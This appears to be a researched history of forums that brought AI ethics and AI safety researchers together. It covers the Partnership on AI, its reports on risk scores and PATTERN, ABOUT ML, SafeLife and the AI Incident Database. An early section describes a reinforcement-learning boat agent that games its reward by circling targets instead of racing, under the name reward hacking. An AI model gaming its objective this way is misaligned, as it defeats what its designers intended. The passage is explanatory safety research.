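# Forums that brought AI ethics and AI safety researchers together, 2016 to 2026

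## Two research communities and the idea of convening them

AI ethics is research on the present social harms of AI, such as bias, unfair decisions, surveillance and lack of accountability. AI safety is research on keeping AI systems, especially highly capable future ones, from causing accidents or escaping human control. The two fields grew up at about the same time, often inside the same universities and companies, but their members seldom write papers together, as Roytburg and Miller (2025) found in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Since 2016, people have set up organisations, conferences and workshops to get the two fields talking. A mixed forum is any of these that sets out to include researchers from both fields. Several mixed forums have drifted, meaning that over time their participants, agenda or output moved toward one of the two communities.

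### What each community worked on

The academic side of AI ethics often goes by the acronym FATE, for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. It began to organise in December 2014, when *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (Hardt and Barocas, 2014) announced a one-day workshop in Montreal at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference since renamed NeurIPS. The workshop covered the growing role of machine learning (software that derives its rules from data) in decisions about commerce, employment, healthcare, education and policing. One participant, the blogger mathbabe, recalls in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014) leaving a job in 2011 to study these questions and knowing of nobody else who did. The workshop three years later brought together lawyers, computer scientists and policy people.

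The field's best-known case dates from May 2016, when ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS. Courts in several American states were using this commercial product to score how likely a defendant was to commit another crime, based on 137 questions, none of them about race. Journalists obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. The software was right about equally often for Black and white defendants, roughly 61 percent of the time, but it more often overestimated the risk for Black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had labelled 44.9 percent of the Black defendants higher risk, compared with 23.5 percent of the white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 47.7 percent of the white defendants lower risk, compared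 with 28.0 percent of the Black ones. Northpointe, the vendor, disputed the analysis and kept the calculation behind the scores secret.

The typical problem in AI safety is very different. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play a boat-racing game by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a good race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

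*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had described this kind of failure six months earlier under the name reward hacking, in which the designer's stated objective has an easy solution that satisfies it formally but defeats its purpose. The paper treated reward hacking as one source of accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design, and illustrated four others with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, or need human judgement more often than humans can supply it. It might experiment with a wet mop near an electrical outlet, or carry habits from one workplace into another where they are dangerous. None of these problems requires a superintelligent machine, and the paper was partly an effort to move the discussion away from such machines. Amodei and colleagues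 thought that talk of extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative. They contrasted their experimental approach with the more philosophical work on very advanced AI at two older groups, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley.

The two communities also published in different places. The early fairness literature was scattered. A list compiled by the Algorithmic Fairness and Opacity Working Group (2018) includes items from a law review and newspapers, a White House report, and computer science papers. In February 2018 the field gained its own two-day conference in New York, now called FAccT, whose papers appear in PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018). Safety researchers had no equivalent and met at events such as MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*,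 which ran in Berkeley from late May to mid-June 2016. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected papers from both fields in 2025. They could take the ethics papers from the proceedings of two conferences, but they found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety alone. They had to search the websites of laboratories and individuals because much of the newest safety work appeared as preprints and blog posts.

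Safety research had little money and few funders. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, the Oxford and Berkeley institutes did almost all such work in 2014 and spent $1.75 million between them. Spending reached about $3.3 million in 2015 and perhaps $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some safety programme. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the long-term risks of technology, paid for part of the work on *Concrete Problems*, and the foundation Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. By comparison, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts total safety funding for 2024 at about $111 million. Ethics research seems to have relied more on salaries at universities and corporate laboratories. The organisers of the first FAT* Conference, held in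 New York in 2018, credited grants and unrestricted gifts.

These labels are rough, and the two communities overlap. Amodei and colleagues themselves listed fairness, privacy and transparency as related problems and expected a "fruitful intersection" with their own. In the set of conference papers from 2020 to 2025 that Roytburg and Miller studied, about half of the authors with two or more papers count as mixed, although fewer than one paper in ten does. The first figure is probably too high, because the classification rests on keywords and a single safety term in a long list of ethics papers is enough to make an author mixed.

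### Reasons to meet

The intellectual case for a joint conversation is that the typical problems of both fields involve a system that, like the boat in the lagoon, does well by the measure it was given but not what its makers intended. Moritz Hardt, one of the organisers of the Montreal workshop, gives the example of a company that trains a model to tell real names from false ones. The model may learn that a first name which occurs only once in the data is probably invented, and this rule may work well across the whole population. But the model will then reject the real, distinctive names of people in a small ethnic minority. No programmer wanted this, and it can happen even when the data are representative.

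The White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (National Science and Technology Council, 2016) retells Hardt's example and concludes more generally that fairness and safety are related "at a technical level", since practitioners in both try to avoid unintended behaviour and to produce evidence that justifies confidence in a system. Roytburg and Miller add more specific parallels. Ethics researchers want decisions that the people affected can understand, while safety researchers want to see inside opaque models. Both also need a way for people to supervise systems too complex to check step by step.

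The overlap has limits, though. Someone who sees failure as a badly specified objective will look for a better one, while many ethics researchers would first ask who chose the objective and whether anyone should build the system at all. Even if a courtroom risk score had perfectly balanced error rates, they could still ask whether anyone should build it.

A more practical reason was that both communities were addressing the same few companies and officials. In the summer of 2016 Dario Amodei worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and Meredith Whittaker, who was about to co-chair a symposium on AI and inequality, ran another research group at Google. Her co-chair, Kate Crawford, worked for Microsoft. So did Eric Horvitz, who spoke at a safety workshop that June. *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016) is the testimony he gave a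 Senate subcommittee in November, when he was also co-chair of the new Partnership on AI. A company or government that hears unconnected warnings from two groups of experts can act on whichever is cheaper to address, or wait for the experts to agree.

Bringing the two groups together also risked a public quarrel between experts. The main complaint from the ethics side is what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, that attention, talent and money spent on speculative catastrophes are not available for harms that people, disproportionately from marginalised groups, already suffer. The engineering side replies that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague to build into a system. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe a struggle over scarce attention and funding, which at its worst leads to personal attacks and puts newcomers off. Both accounts date from long after 2016,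 so they are better evidence of how the dispute developed than of what early convenors feared. The dispute in 2016 is unlikely to have been mainly about money, because safety spending was only a few million dollars a year. Attention is a more plausible cause, since prominent industry figures had been warning the public about superintelligence.

The National Science and Technology Council's Committee on Technology judged that the right near-term policies were almost exactly the same whether or not the long-term fears were justified, and that work on present security, privacy and safety risks was the best preparation for more distant ones. If so, much of the dispute is unnecessary. But the committee also concluded that fears about superintelligence should not be the main driver of policy, which was roughly the position of one side.

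### The White House workshops of 2016

The same administration had just run a series of public events on AI, which shows what happens when nobody deliberately brings the two communities together. *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence* (Darrow, 2016) reported that the administration's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) announced four workshops on 3 May 2016. Some later accounts, including the AI Now Institute's, still give four, but the official list has five, as does the count by Felten and Lyons (2016), who worked on the initiative at OSTP. The additional event is the Palo Alto session, which is missing from the dates in The Kurzweil Library's *White House to study benefits and risks of AI* (2016), a notice from that May.

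| Date in 2016 | City | Subject | Co-hosts with OSTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | AI, law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of AI, Computing Community Consortium |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and societal benefit | Stanford University |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | AI technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
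| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts of AI | National Economic Council, New York University |

More than 2,000 people attended the meetings in person. Justice, fairness and accountability were a common theme in Seattle, New York and Washington, while a separate meeting in Pittsburgh covered safety.

The guests at each event reflected its subject. Tech Policy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists Crawford and the law scholars Ryan Calo, Deirdre Mulligan and Jack Balkin among the speakers in Seattle. Crawford and Whittaker then chaired the New York event, which they called AI Now. About 100 experts discussed inequality, labour, health and ethics in private for a day before an evening session for the public. The event's full title ended with "in the Near-Term". Crawford told the audience, "These are the structural issues of the present," according to NYU Law's *NYU's Information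 Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016).

Nine days earlier, discussion in Pittsburgh had centred on verification and control. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* lists Amodei, Horvitz and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute as speakers at a technical workshop on 27 June, the day before the public one. Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the organisers' aim as connecting a different set of communities: AI researchers, people who apply AI, and specialists in assurance, the engineering discipline of showing that a system will behave as it should. It was not a gathering of people worried about superintelligence either, and an attendee who was interested in that subject wrote in *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference* that it came up less often than a reader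 of the notes might think.

The separation was not complete. Anupam Datta spoke on the public day in Pittsburgh, and the government's final report, in its discussion of accountability, cites his research on testing algorithms for hidden influences. Ed Felten of OSTP took part in both Seattle and Pittsburgh. There was nothing sinister about giving different subjects different days, but it left the civil servants who wrote up the results to connect them, and they only partly did. The National Science and Technology Council put fairness and safety into one chapter, under separate headings. In two of that chapter's four recommendations, it asks federal agencies to check that systems which make decisions about individuals are effective and fair. In another, it asks AI and safety professionals to build up a field of safety engineering. Only the recommendation on what schools and universities should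 teach covers both subjects.

### Kinds of forum and how to compare them

People who wanted more than this could choose from several formats, and the format largely determines who controls the guest list and for how long.

A membership body, such as the Partnership on AI, has staff, a budget and a continuing agenda, and its members can leave. An invitation-only conference, such as the one at Asilomar in 2017, lasts a few days, and the hosts choose every participant. Some workshops, such as those in Oxford in 2017 and San Francisco in 2019, are held to produce a report, and the people who write it may matter more than the people who attended. A workshop attached to a larger conference is cheap to organise and draws on the people already attending, who at a machine learning conference are mostly machine learning researchers. A panel at one such workshop in 2019, described in NeurIPS's *Approaches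 to Understanding AI*, discussed what ethics, fairness and safety share and whether they are incompatible in places. A standing conference meets regularly and accepts papers through review, so its character depends on who submits and who reviews.

None of these formats guarantees that the two communities will talk to each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for events where both communities attend and present their priorities on parallel panels but avoid every hard question. Such an event would look successful if judged only by its participant list.

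Four questions help to tell the cases apart: who convened and paid for the forum, who came, what it produced, and what anyone did with the product. The first two bear most directly on drift, since hosts tend to invite people they know and researchers tend to return to places where their own work gets attention. The fourth is the hardest to answer. A report or list of principles stays online, but a company that changes its practice after reading one has no particular reason to announce it.

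## The Partnership on AI: founding, members and working groups

The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit membership organisation that large technology companies set up in 2016. Both AI ethics and AI safety groups joined the following year. The Partnership is a multistakeholder body, meaning that companies, civil society groups and academics all hold membership or board seats.

### Founding, money and the board

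Researchers from five companies announced the Partnership in New York on 28 September 2016. They were Ralf Herbrich of Amazon, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Francesca Rossi of IBM, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. Suleyman wrote in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016) that they wanted a forum for open discussion of the benefits and challenges of AI.

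The founding companies promised research and advice on topics ranging from ethics, fairness and inclusivity to the trustworthiness, reliability and robustness of AI, as Parloff reported in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (2016). The list included subjects that both ethics and safety researchers worked on. The companies did not intend to lobby governments. Parloff suspected that they partly wanted to calm the public, and he considered fears of runaway superintelligence irrational or at least premature. Nick Bostrom, whose Future of Humanity Institute took such fears seriously, nevertheless endorsed the initiative on the Partnership on AI's *About Us* page.

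The companies pledged money for several years but did not disclose how much, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. Horvitz nevertheless promised a "fiercely independent" organisation. A funding rule described on the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* page is meant to protect that independence. Corporate donors give general support and cannot earmark it for particular projects. This stops a company from paying for a particular result, although it can still decline to renew its grant. Foundations also contribute. Revenue was $7.25 million in 2017 and $10.53 million in 2018, and staff projected $8.14 million for 2019, according to the Partnership on AI's *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020). The 2017 figure probably exceeds what the whole field of AI safety spent in 2016.

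The founders planned a board of ten, with one seat for each company and five for people from academia and nonprofits. Apple's arrival raised the number to twelve. TechNewsWorld's *Apple Formally Joins High-Powered AI Partnership* gives the six outside directors:

- Dario Amodei of OpenAI
- Subbarao Kambhampati of the Association for the Advancement of AI
- Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley
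- Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU)
- Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation
- Jason Furman of the Peterson Institute for International Economics

The bylaws require equal numbers of company and non-company directors, and Google and DeepMind share one seat. Directors approve the general strategy and every application for membership, but do not decide what individual projects conclude. The bylaws do not require equal numbers of AI ethics and AI safety researchers. Amodei was the only safety researcher among the six non-company directors, Mulligan and Rose were closest to AI ethics, and the other three belonged to neither field.

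The Partnership on AI's own pages differ on whether Apple was a founder. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists Apple among six companies that established the body in late 2016, while *Progress Through Partnership*, a timeline for the tenth anniversary, lists five companies, without Apple. Apple took no part in the September announcement and joined publicly on 27 January 2017, the date of Vanian's report *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group* (2017). According to AppleInsider's *Apple officially named as founding member of Partnership for AI*, the Partnership named Apple a founding member and explained that it had been collaborating since before the launch. The board's first meeting was due on 3 February. So five companies launched the organisation, but Apple has the title of founding member and had a board seat from the start.

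### Who joined in 2017

The Partnership on AI announced 22 new members on 16 May 2017 and another 21 on 17 October, bringing the total to 53. If Google and DeepMind are counted separately, 19 of these were companies. The table groups the other 34 by the community whose work most resembles their own. The grouping is rough, and a few placements are debatable.

| Closest community | Members by May 2017 | Joined in October 2017 |
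|---|---|---|
| AI ethics, digital rights and civil liberties (18) | ACLU, Center for Democracy & Technology, Centre for Internet and Society (India), Data & Society, Digital Asia Hub, Electronic Frontier Foundation, Future of Privacy Forum, Human Rights Watch, Upturn | AI Now Institute, Amnesty International, Article 19, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Doteveryone, Hastings Center, Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, Oxford Internet Institute, University of Washington Tech Policy Lab |
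| AI safety (4) | OpenAI, Future of Humanity Institute | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Future of Life Institute |
| Both (1) | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | |
| Neither in particular (11) | Association for the Advancement of AI, Allen Institute for AI, AI Forum of New Zealand, UNICEF, XPRIZE Foundation | Association for Computing Machinery, Fraunhofer IAO, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Omidyar Network, Tufts University's human-robot interaction lab, University College London's engineering faculty |

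Ethics and rights groups in the Partnership outnumbered safety groups by more than four to one. The table understates the safety side because some safety researchers worked at member companies, especially at DeepMind. The gap later widened. By the end of 2019 the Partnership had more than 100 members, and the new ones included the digital rights group Access Now, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, the LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD and the racial equity institute PolicyLink. The safety groups were the same four as in 2017, and the Partnership now listed one of them, OpenAI, with the companies.

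Data & Society, a research institute in New York, joined in the hope that careful research on social conditions could clear up a debate full of "utopian dreaming and dystopian anxiety". Roman, in *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (May 2017), wondered how much influence ethics groups would have where good practice conflicted with the member companies' business interests.

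### From seven pillars to three working groups

The Partnership at first organised its plans under seven headings, which it called thematic pillars:

1. Safety-critical AI
2. Fair, transparent and accountable AI
3. Collaborations between people and AI systems
4. AI, labor and the economy
5. Social and societal influences of AI
6. AI and social good
7. Special initiatives

The last pillar had disappeared by 2018. The second matches the academic ethics agenda almost word for word. The first fits AI safety less closely than its name suggests, since the founders' description of it concerns the use of AI in areas such as healthcare and transportation. They asked that such systems be aligned with the ethics and preferences of the people they affect, but did not mention highly capable future systems.

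In October 2017 the Partnership hired its first executive director, Terah Lyons, formerly of the White House. Members met in Berlin the same month. That meeting and later member surveys led to three working groups, according to *The Partnership on AI* (Heer, 2018), written by a member of the fairness group. The groups began work in spring 2018 and soon involved more than 150 people in total.

| Working group | First meeting | Co-chairs |
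|---|---|---|
| AI, Labor, and the Economy | New York, April 2018 | Elonnai Hickok (Centre for Internet and Society), Michael Chui (McKinsey) |
| Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI | London, 10 May 2018, at DeepMind | Edward Felten (Princeton), Verity Harding (DeepMind) |
| Safety-Critical AI | San Francisco, last of the three, at Microsoft | Peter Eckersley (Electronic Frontier Foundation), Ashish Kapoor (Microsoft) |

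Each group had one co-chair from a company and one from outside, the same balance as on the board. Like the White House events that Felten and Lyons had worked on, the groups kept fairness and safety apart.

The members of each group also wrote its charter, a statement of aims and questions, which the Partnership published in *Working Group Charters*. The labour group was to study how to limit disruption to workers and labour markets. The fairness group would develop standards and good practice so that AI does not undermine equality, due process, civil liberties or human rights. The safety group's charter covered both urgent and longer-term questions, including who gets to define "safe", a question an ethics researcher might well ask.

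### The fairness group and the report on risk scores

The fairness group had 70 members from companies, universities and civil society. The Partnership on AI's *Agenda for Working Group kickoff* scheduled the group's first meeting for a single afternoon, with 45 minutes for the draft charter and 45 for the co-chairs' project plan. Heer describes the four projects that came out of it: a set of introductory papers on fairness, transparency and accountability; a collection of case studies; a series of contests called "grand challenges"; and Diverse Voices, a project on how to involve under-represented communities in technology policy. The group met again at Princeton in August.

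The group's best-known product was the *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, which the Partnership published on 26 April 2019. California had passed Senate Bill 10, which would abolish money bail and require courts to use risk-assessment tools when deciding whom to hold before trial. These tools are in the same family as COMPAS, which ProPublica had investigated in 2016. The law prompted the Partnership to examine such tools, first in California and then across the United States. The report included text or suggestions from 30 to 40 member organisations, with especially extensive input from the fairness group.

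The report contains ten requirements that a jurisdiction should meet before it uses such a tool any further. Three concern the statistics. The training data must measure what the tool is meant to predict, developers must measure and reduce bias, and a tool must not combine distinct predictions into one score. Three concern the people who use the scores. Predictions must be easy to interpret, they must come with an estimate of their uncertainty, and users must be trained. The other four concern governance. Policymakers must ensure the tool reflects their policy goals, outsiders must be able to examine its design and data, defendants must be able to contest a result, and the jurisdiction must keep auditing the tool once it is in use.

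The first requirement is the hardest to meet. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but the available data only covers arrests, and police arrest some groups far more often than others for the same conduct. An example in the report is marijuana possession. Black and white Americans use the drug at similar rates, but police arrest Black Americans for possessing it much more often. Similarly, records of missed court dates don't distinguish someone who fled from someone who couldn't find a bus, so a tool may treat poor transport as a sign of danger. A tool can also be highly accurate and still useless. If one person in a hundred will commit a violent crime, a tool that clears everybody is 99 percent accurate.

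The authors concluded that courts should not detain anyone on a score alone, although using scores to release more people automatically might be reasonable. The Partnership on AI's accompanying press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), said more bluntly that policymakers should either stop using the tools for decisions to incarcerate or find ways to meet the ten requirements.

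Members disagreed about whether better tools would ever be acceptable. Some thought the problem was the data, which somebody might one day fix. Others objected in principle to locking up one person because of how similar people had behaved. A tool might also outperform judges and still be worse than some other reform, and the experts the Partnership consulted widely preferred to compare tools with other reforms. For example, if defendants miss court because they have no transport, giving them a lift could do more good than any score.

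The consensus was real but required little of the companies. The front matter warns readers not to attribute the report to any particular member, and the vendor of COMPAS was not a member. VentureBeat's *Partnership on AI* article on the report remarked that criminal justice might seem an odd choice for a body that big AI companies had created, when their own sales of facial recognition were attracting more headlines. Alice Xiang, a researcher on the Partnership's staff, replied that the choice was deliberate. But the Partnership's later paper on facial recognition explained how the systems work and gave policymakers questions to ask. That contrast fits Roman's worry, although two papers are not enough to prove it.

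There is little evidence that courts changed their practices. California's law was already on hold when the report appeared, because opponents had secured a referendum on it. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a member group that works on technology and civil rights, knew of no American jurisdiction that came close to meeting the ten requirements. The clearest early response came from Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supports risk assessment. Its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), published four days after the report, agreed with the report's principles and continued to defend validated tools as a fairer approach to pretrial justice. Since both opponents and supporters of risk assessment could endorse the list, it may have been more useful as a shared vocabulary than as a limit on the tools' use.

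### The statement against PATTERN

A year later the Partnership criticised a specific tool, PATTERN. The Justice Department had released it in the summer of 2019, after Congress ordered a new risk assessment for federal prisoners in the First Step Act of 2018. Cyphert (2020) describes in *Reprogramming Recidivism* how officials soon used it in a way nobody had expected. On 26 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread through prisons, Attorney General William Barr issued a memo on which inmates to move to home confinement. Inmates with a PATTERN score above "minimum", the lowest risk level, were not to have priority.

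In *Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used*, published on 30 April, Fogliato, Xiang and Chouldechova (2020) objected to using PATTERN to decide which prisoners to transfer home early during the pandemic. PATTERN predicts whether a released prisoner will be rearrested, but rearrests are often for minor offences, so the prediction is a poor guide to danger. Its developers had not designed or tested it for early transfers, in a pandemic or otherwise. It also gives so much weight to age and criminal record that a young inmate with lung disease and a history of petty offences would miss out on a transfer. The three researchers expected racial disparities too. An earlier version had given the minimum score to 7 percent of African American men and 30 percent of white men, according to the Partnership on AI's *Taking a Stand Against AI Misuse*. *Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used* allowed that the tool might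 still be useful for its original purpose, assigning prisoners to programmes that reduce reoffending.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to Attorney General Barr* had made much the same case on behalf of a civil rights coalition before the Partnership did. PATTERN was still in use despite these objections in January 2022, when WUNC's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners win early release* (2022) reported that it underpredicted the risk of violent reoffending for some prisoners of colour. An ACLU lawyer cited Justice Department figures showing 7 percent of Black people and 21 percent of white people in the minimum-risk category.

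The two criminal justice papers also had different authors. Dozens of member organisations contributed to the first. Staff and research fellows wrote the second and noted that it did not reflect the views of any particular member, but the anniversary timeline presents it as the position of the whole Partnership. Staff could work faster and name a target, but a government agency had less reason to think that Microsoft or the ACLU supported their position.

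### ABOUT ML

The third product, ABOUT ML, grew out of meetings among Hanna Wallach, Meg Mitchell, Jenn Wortman Vaughan and Timnit Gebru, according to the Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Origin Story*. They had already worked on documentation standards, including datasheets, which record how a dataset was created and what it is for, and model cards, which do the same for a trained model and add its test results. The Partnership launched the project in the spring of 2019. Its name is short for Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine learning Lifecycles. The paper *ABOUT ML* (Raji and Yang, 2019) presented the project to researchers that December.

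ABOUT ML asks developers to document a system at every stage from design to deployment, including its data, its algorithms, its performance and the maintenance it needs. The documentation should help the public, policymakers and affected communities as well as engineers. Writing it is also meant to make developers think, because a team that has to record who labelled its data, and for what purpose, may notice a problem in time to fix it.

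Of the three products, this one has the longest record of use, although the record is the Partnership's own. The Partnership's timeline lists a 2020 citation by the "National Security Council" in recommendations to Congress, which probably means the National Security Commission on AI, and a reference document in 2021. For 2022, it lists a citation in the White House's AI Bill of Rights and pilots with the United Nations humanitarian office OCHA, the software company Intuit and a smaller firm, Biologit. Citations are weaker evidence of use than pilots, and none of the three pilots was at a founding company.

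### One membership, separate rooms

The two communities mostly worked in separate groups, which had different chairs, charters and projects and first met in different cities. None of the fairness group's four original projects dealt with AI safety, and neither did the three outputs it was known for. Members of both communities could meet at the annual gathering of all partners, which drew more than 200 people in 2019, but a two-day meeting of that size provides little basis for joint research.

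Eckersley is the best counterexample. He co-chaired the safety group and became the Partnership's director of research in September 2018. In a note on his homepage, he also counts himself among the people who convened the fairness report, *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*. But he had come from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, so his move is weak evidence of whether researchers from places like the Future of Humanity Institute ever worked on fairness. Without attendance lists for the groups, nobody can say how many others worked on both safety and fairness.

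The groups also came to differ in size. The 2019 annual report highlights four signature projects that drew on the wider membership: the criminal justice report, ABOUT ML, work on manipulated media, and advice on visas for AI researchers. Three of these deal with present harms or accountability, and none came from the safety group. Safety appears in the report under in-house research and in plans for new benchmarks. According to the Partnership on AI's job advertisement *PAI Program Lead*, the fairness work had its own head of research and a team of staff by 2020.

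## The Partnership on AI's work on safety-critical AI and publication norms

The Partnership's safety group, which Eckersley and Kapoor chaired from spring 2018, had room for both communities on paper. Its charter, *Safety-Critical AI*, describes safety as an "urgent short-term question" in fields such as medicine, transport and computer security, and as a "pressing longer-term question" about technologies that will become more capable. Members planned to study attacks on deployed systems and ways of measuring how safe a system is, and thought they might produce best practices, datasets, benchmarks, test environments or contests.

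The Partnership's main work in this area consists of a benchmark called SafeLife, a database of AI failures, and recommendations on how to publish risky research. Only SafeLife is AI safety research in the narrow sense.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) addresses what safety researchers call negative side effects, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. Designers could penalise a robot for breaking vases, but they cannot list everything else it might break. A useful test therefore has to check whether an agent avoids damage that it was not specifically trained to avoid.

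SafeLife is a game on a 26-by-26 grid that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Each square is alive or dead. A dead square with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, a live square with fewer than two or more than three live neighbours dies, and the rest stay as they are. These rules produce patterns that stand still, oscillate or spread, so a small disturbance in one corner can change much of the board. The agent walks around adding and removing live squares. It earns three points for each one it creates in a blue target area and one point for each red one it removes. The board also contains green patterns, which are worth no points. A careful agent would leave these alone rather than walk through them.

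To score the damage, the software runs each level twice for the same number of steps, once with the agent and once without. Comparing these two runs, rather than the final and starting boards, excludes changes that were going to happen anyway. Because the board can be chaotic, a comparison at a single moment could mislead, so the software runs both versions for another 1,000 steps and works out how often each square was green. It then calculates the least effort needed to turn one pattern into the other by moving green across the grid. Moving one square's worth of green a distance of *d* squares adds tanh(*d*/5) to the total, which is about 0.2 for one square and 0.96 for ten. Green that has vanished altogether adds 1. The software divides the total by the amount of green at stake to get the final score, and zero means that the agent did no lasting damage.

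Wainwright and Eckersley trained some agents only to earn points. They trained others with a simple penalty for every square that differed from its state at the start of the level. Each agent then played 100 levels of each type ten times.

| Task | Penalty | Average share of task completed | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns on a static board | 0 | 48% | 0.35 |
| | 1 | 42% | 0.21 |
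| | 2 | 27% | 0.13 |
| Remove patterns from a static board | 0 | 76% | 0.27 |
| | 1 | 70% | 0.19 |
| | 2 | 53% | 0.10 |
| Remove patterns while new ones appear at random | 0 | 76% | 0.28 |
| | 1 | 29% | 0.10 |
| | 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Reach the exit past moving patterns | 0 | 64% of levels | 0.62 |
| | 0.1 | 6.7% of levels | 0.65 |
| | 0.2 | 3.4% of levels | 0.75 |

On static boards, a moderate penalty reduced the damage but modestly lowered performance. The penalty worked badly on boards that changed by themselves, because the penalised agents tried to restore the starting position and so destroyed harmless new patterns they hadn't created. With a penalty of 1.5, the agent did almost no damage because it did almost nothing.

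Within a year, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) introduced a better method, which penalised an agent for actions that changed its ability to achieve another, randomly generated goal. The idea is that destroying things tends to limit an agent's options, whatever its goal. On a task where the agent had to create patterns while new ones appeared at random, it earned 111 percent of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39 percent of the side effects. The gains were smaller on other tasks. The method prevented only about a quarter of the side effects on one removal task, and on a crowded static board the agent still caused 63 percent of the ordinary agent's side effects while earning less reward. Turner and colleagues also tested their agents on the same boards used for training, which are easier than unfamiliar ones.

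Several safety researchers tried SafeLife before its release, and Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the ABOUT ML paper, commented on a draft. But the benchmark gave ethics researchers little to work on. They would have had most to say about who decides what counts as safe, a question included in the group's charter. A benchmark needs that settled in advance, and in SafeLife two designers settled it by deciding that green squares matter.

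### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database suits both communities better. It is a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, modeled on databases of aviation accidents and computer security vulnerabilities. McGregor (2020) presented it in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* as a Partnership project covering "safety, fairness, or other real world problems". ABOUT ML, the Partnership's documentation project, sponsored the work. Separately, a 2019 workshop in San Francisco had led to a recommendation that developers share incidents.

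A dispute inside the Partnership helps to explain the database's design. In 2018 Google launched a dataset and a competition to reduce bias in image recognition. The fairness group considered endorsing them but could not, because members disagreed about whether anyone should be improving computer vision for use on people at all. McGregor concluded that a body with such a mixed membership would find it hard to prescribe norms, so he built a database that needed less agreement. It stores the reports, and each organisation can add its own system of labels. A civil rights group can sort cases by type of bias and a consultancy by industry, without either having to accept the other's view. At first the incidents had no titles, partly because McGregor expected companies and nonprofits to struggle to agree on them.

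The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors leave out a case if the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The system need not be the main cause, and nobody has to prove that the developer was at fault.

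An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, it is a near harm if a robot begins to move dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. A chatbot's wrong answer normally isn't an incident if nobody relies on it.

Anyone can submit a public document about an incident, such as a news article. If the database already covers the event, an editor adds the document as another report under the existing incident number. Otherwise the editor opens a new incident, with a cautious title, a description of about 500 characters, and entries for the developer, the organisation or person using the system, and whoever suffered the harm. Incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, already had 18 reports in 2020.

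The database opened with more than 1,000 reports. *Lessons for Editors* listed over 750 incidents and 3,000 reports in 2024, and the incident numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. The actual count of incidents is probably a little lower, because editors retire a number when they find a duplicate.

Journalists and researchers use these figures to follow trends. Booth (2026), reporting for *TIME*, used the database to show that reported incidents rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify the reports.

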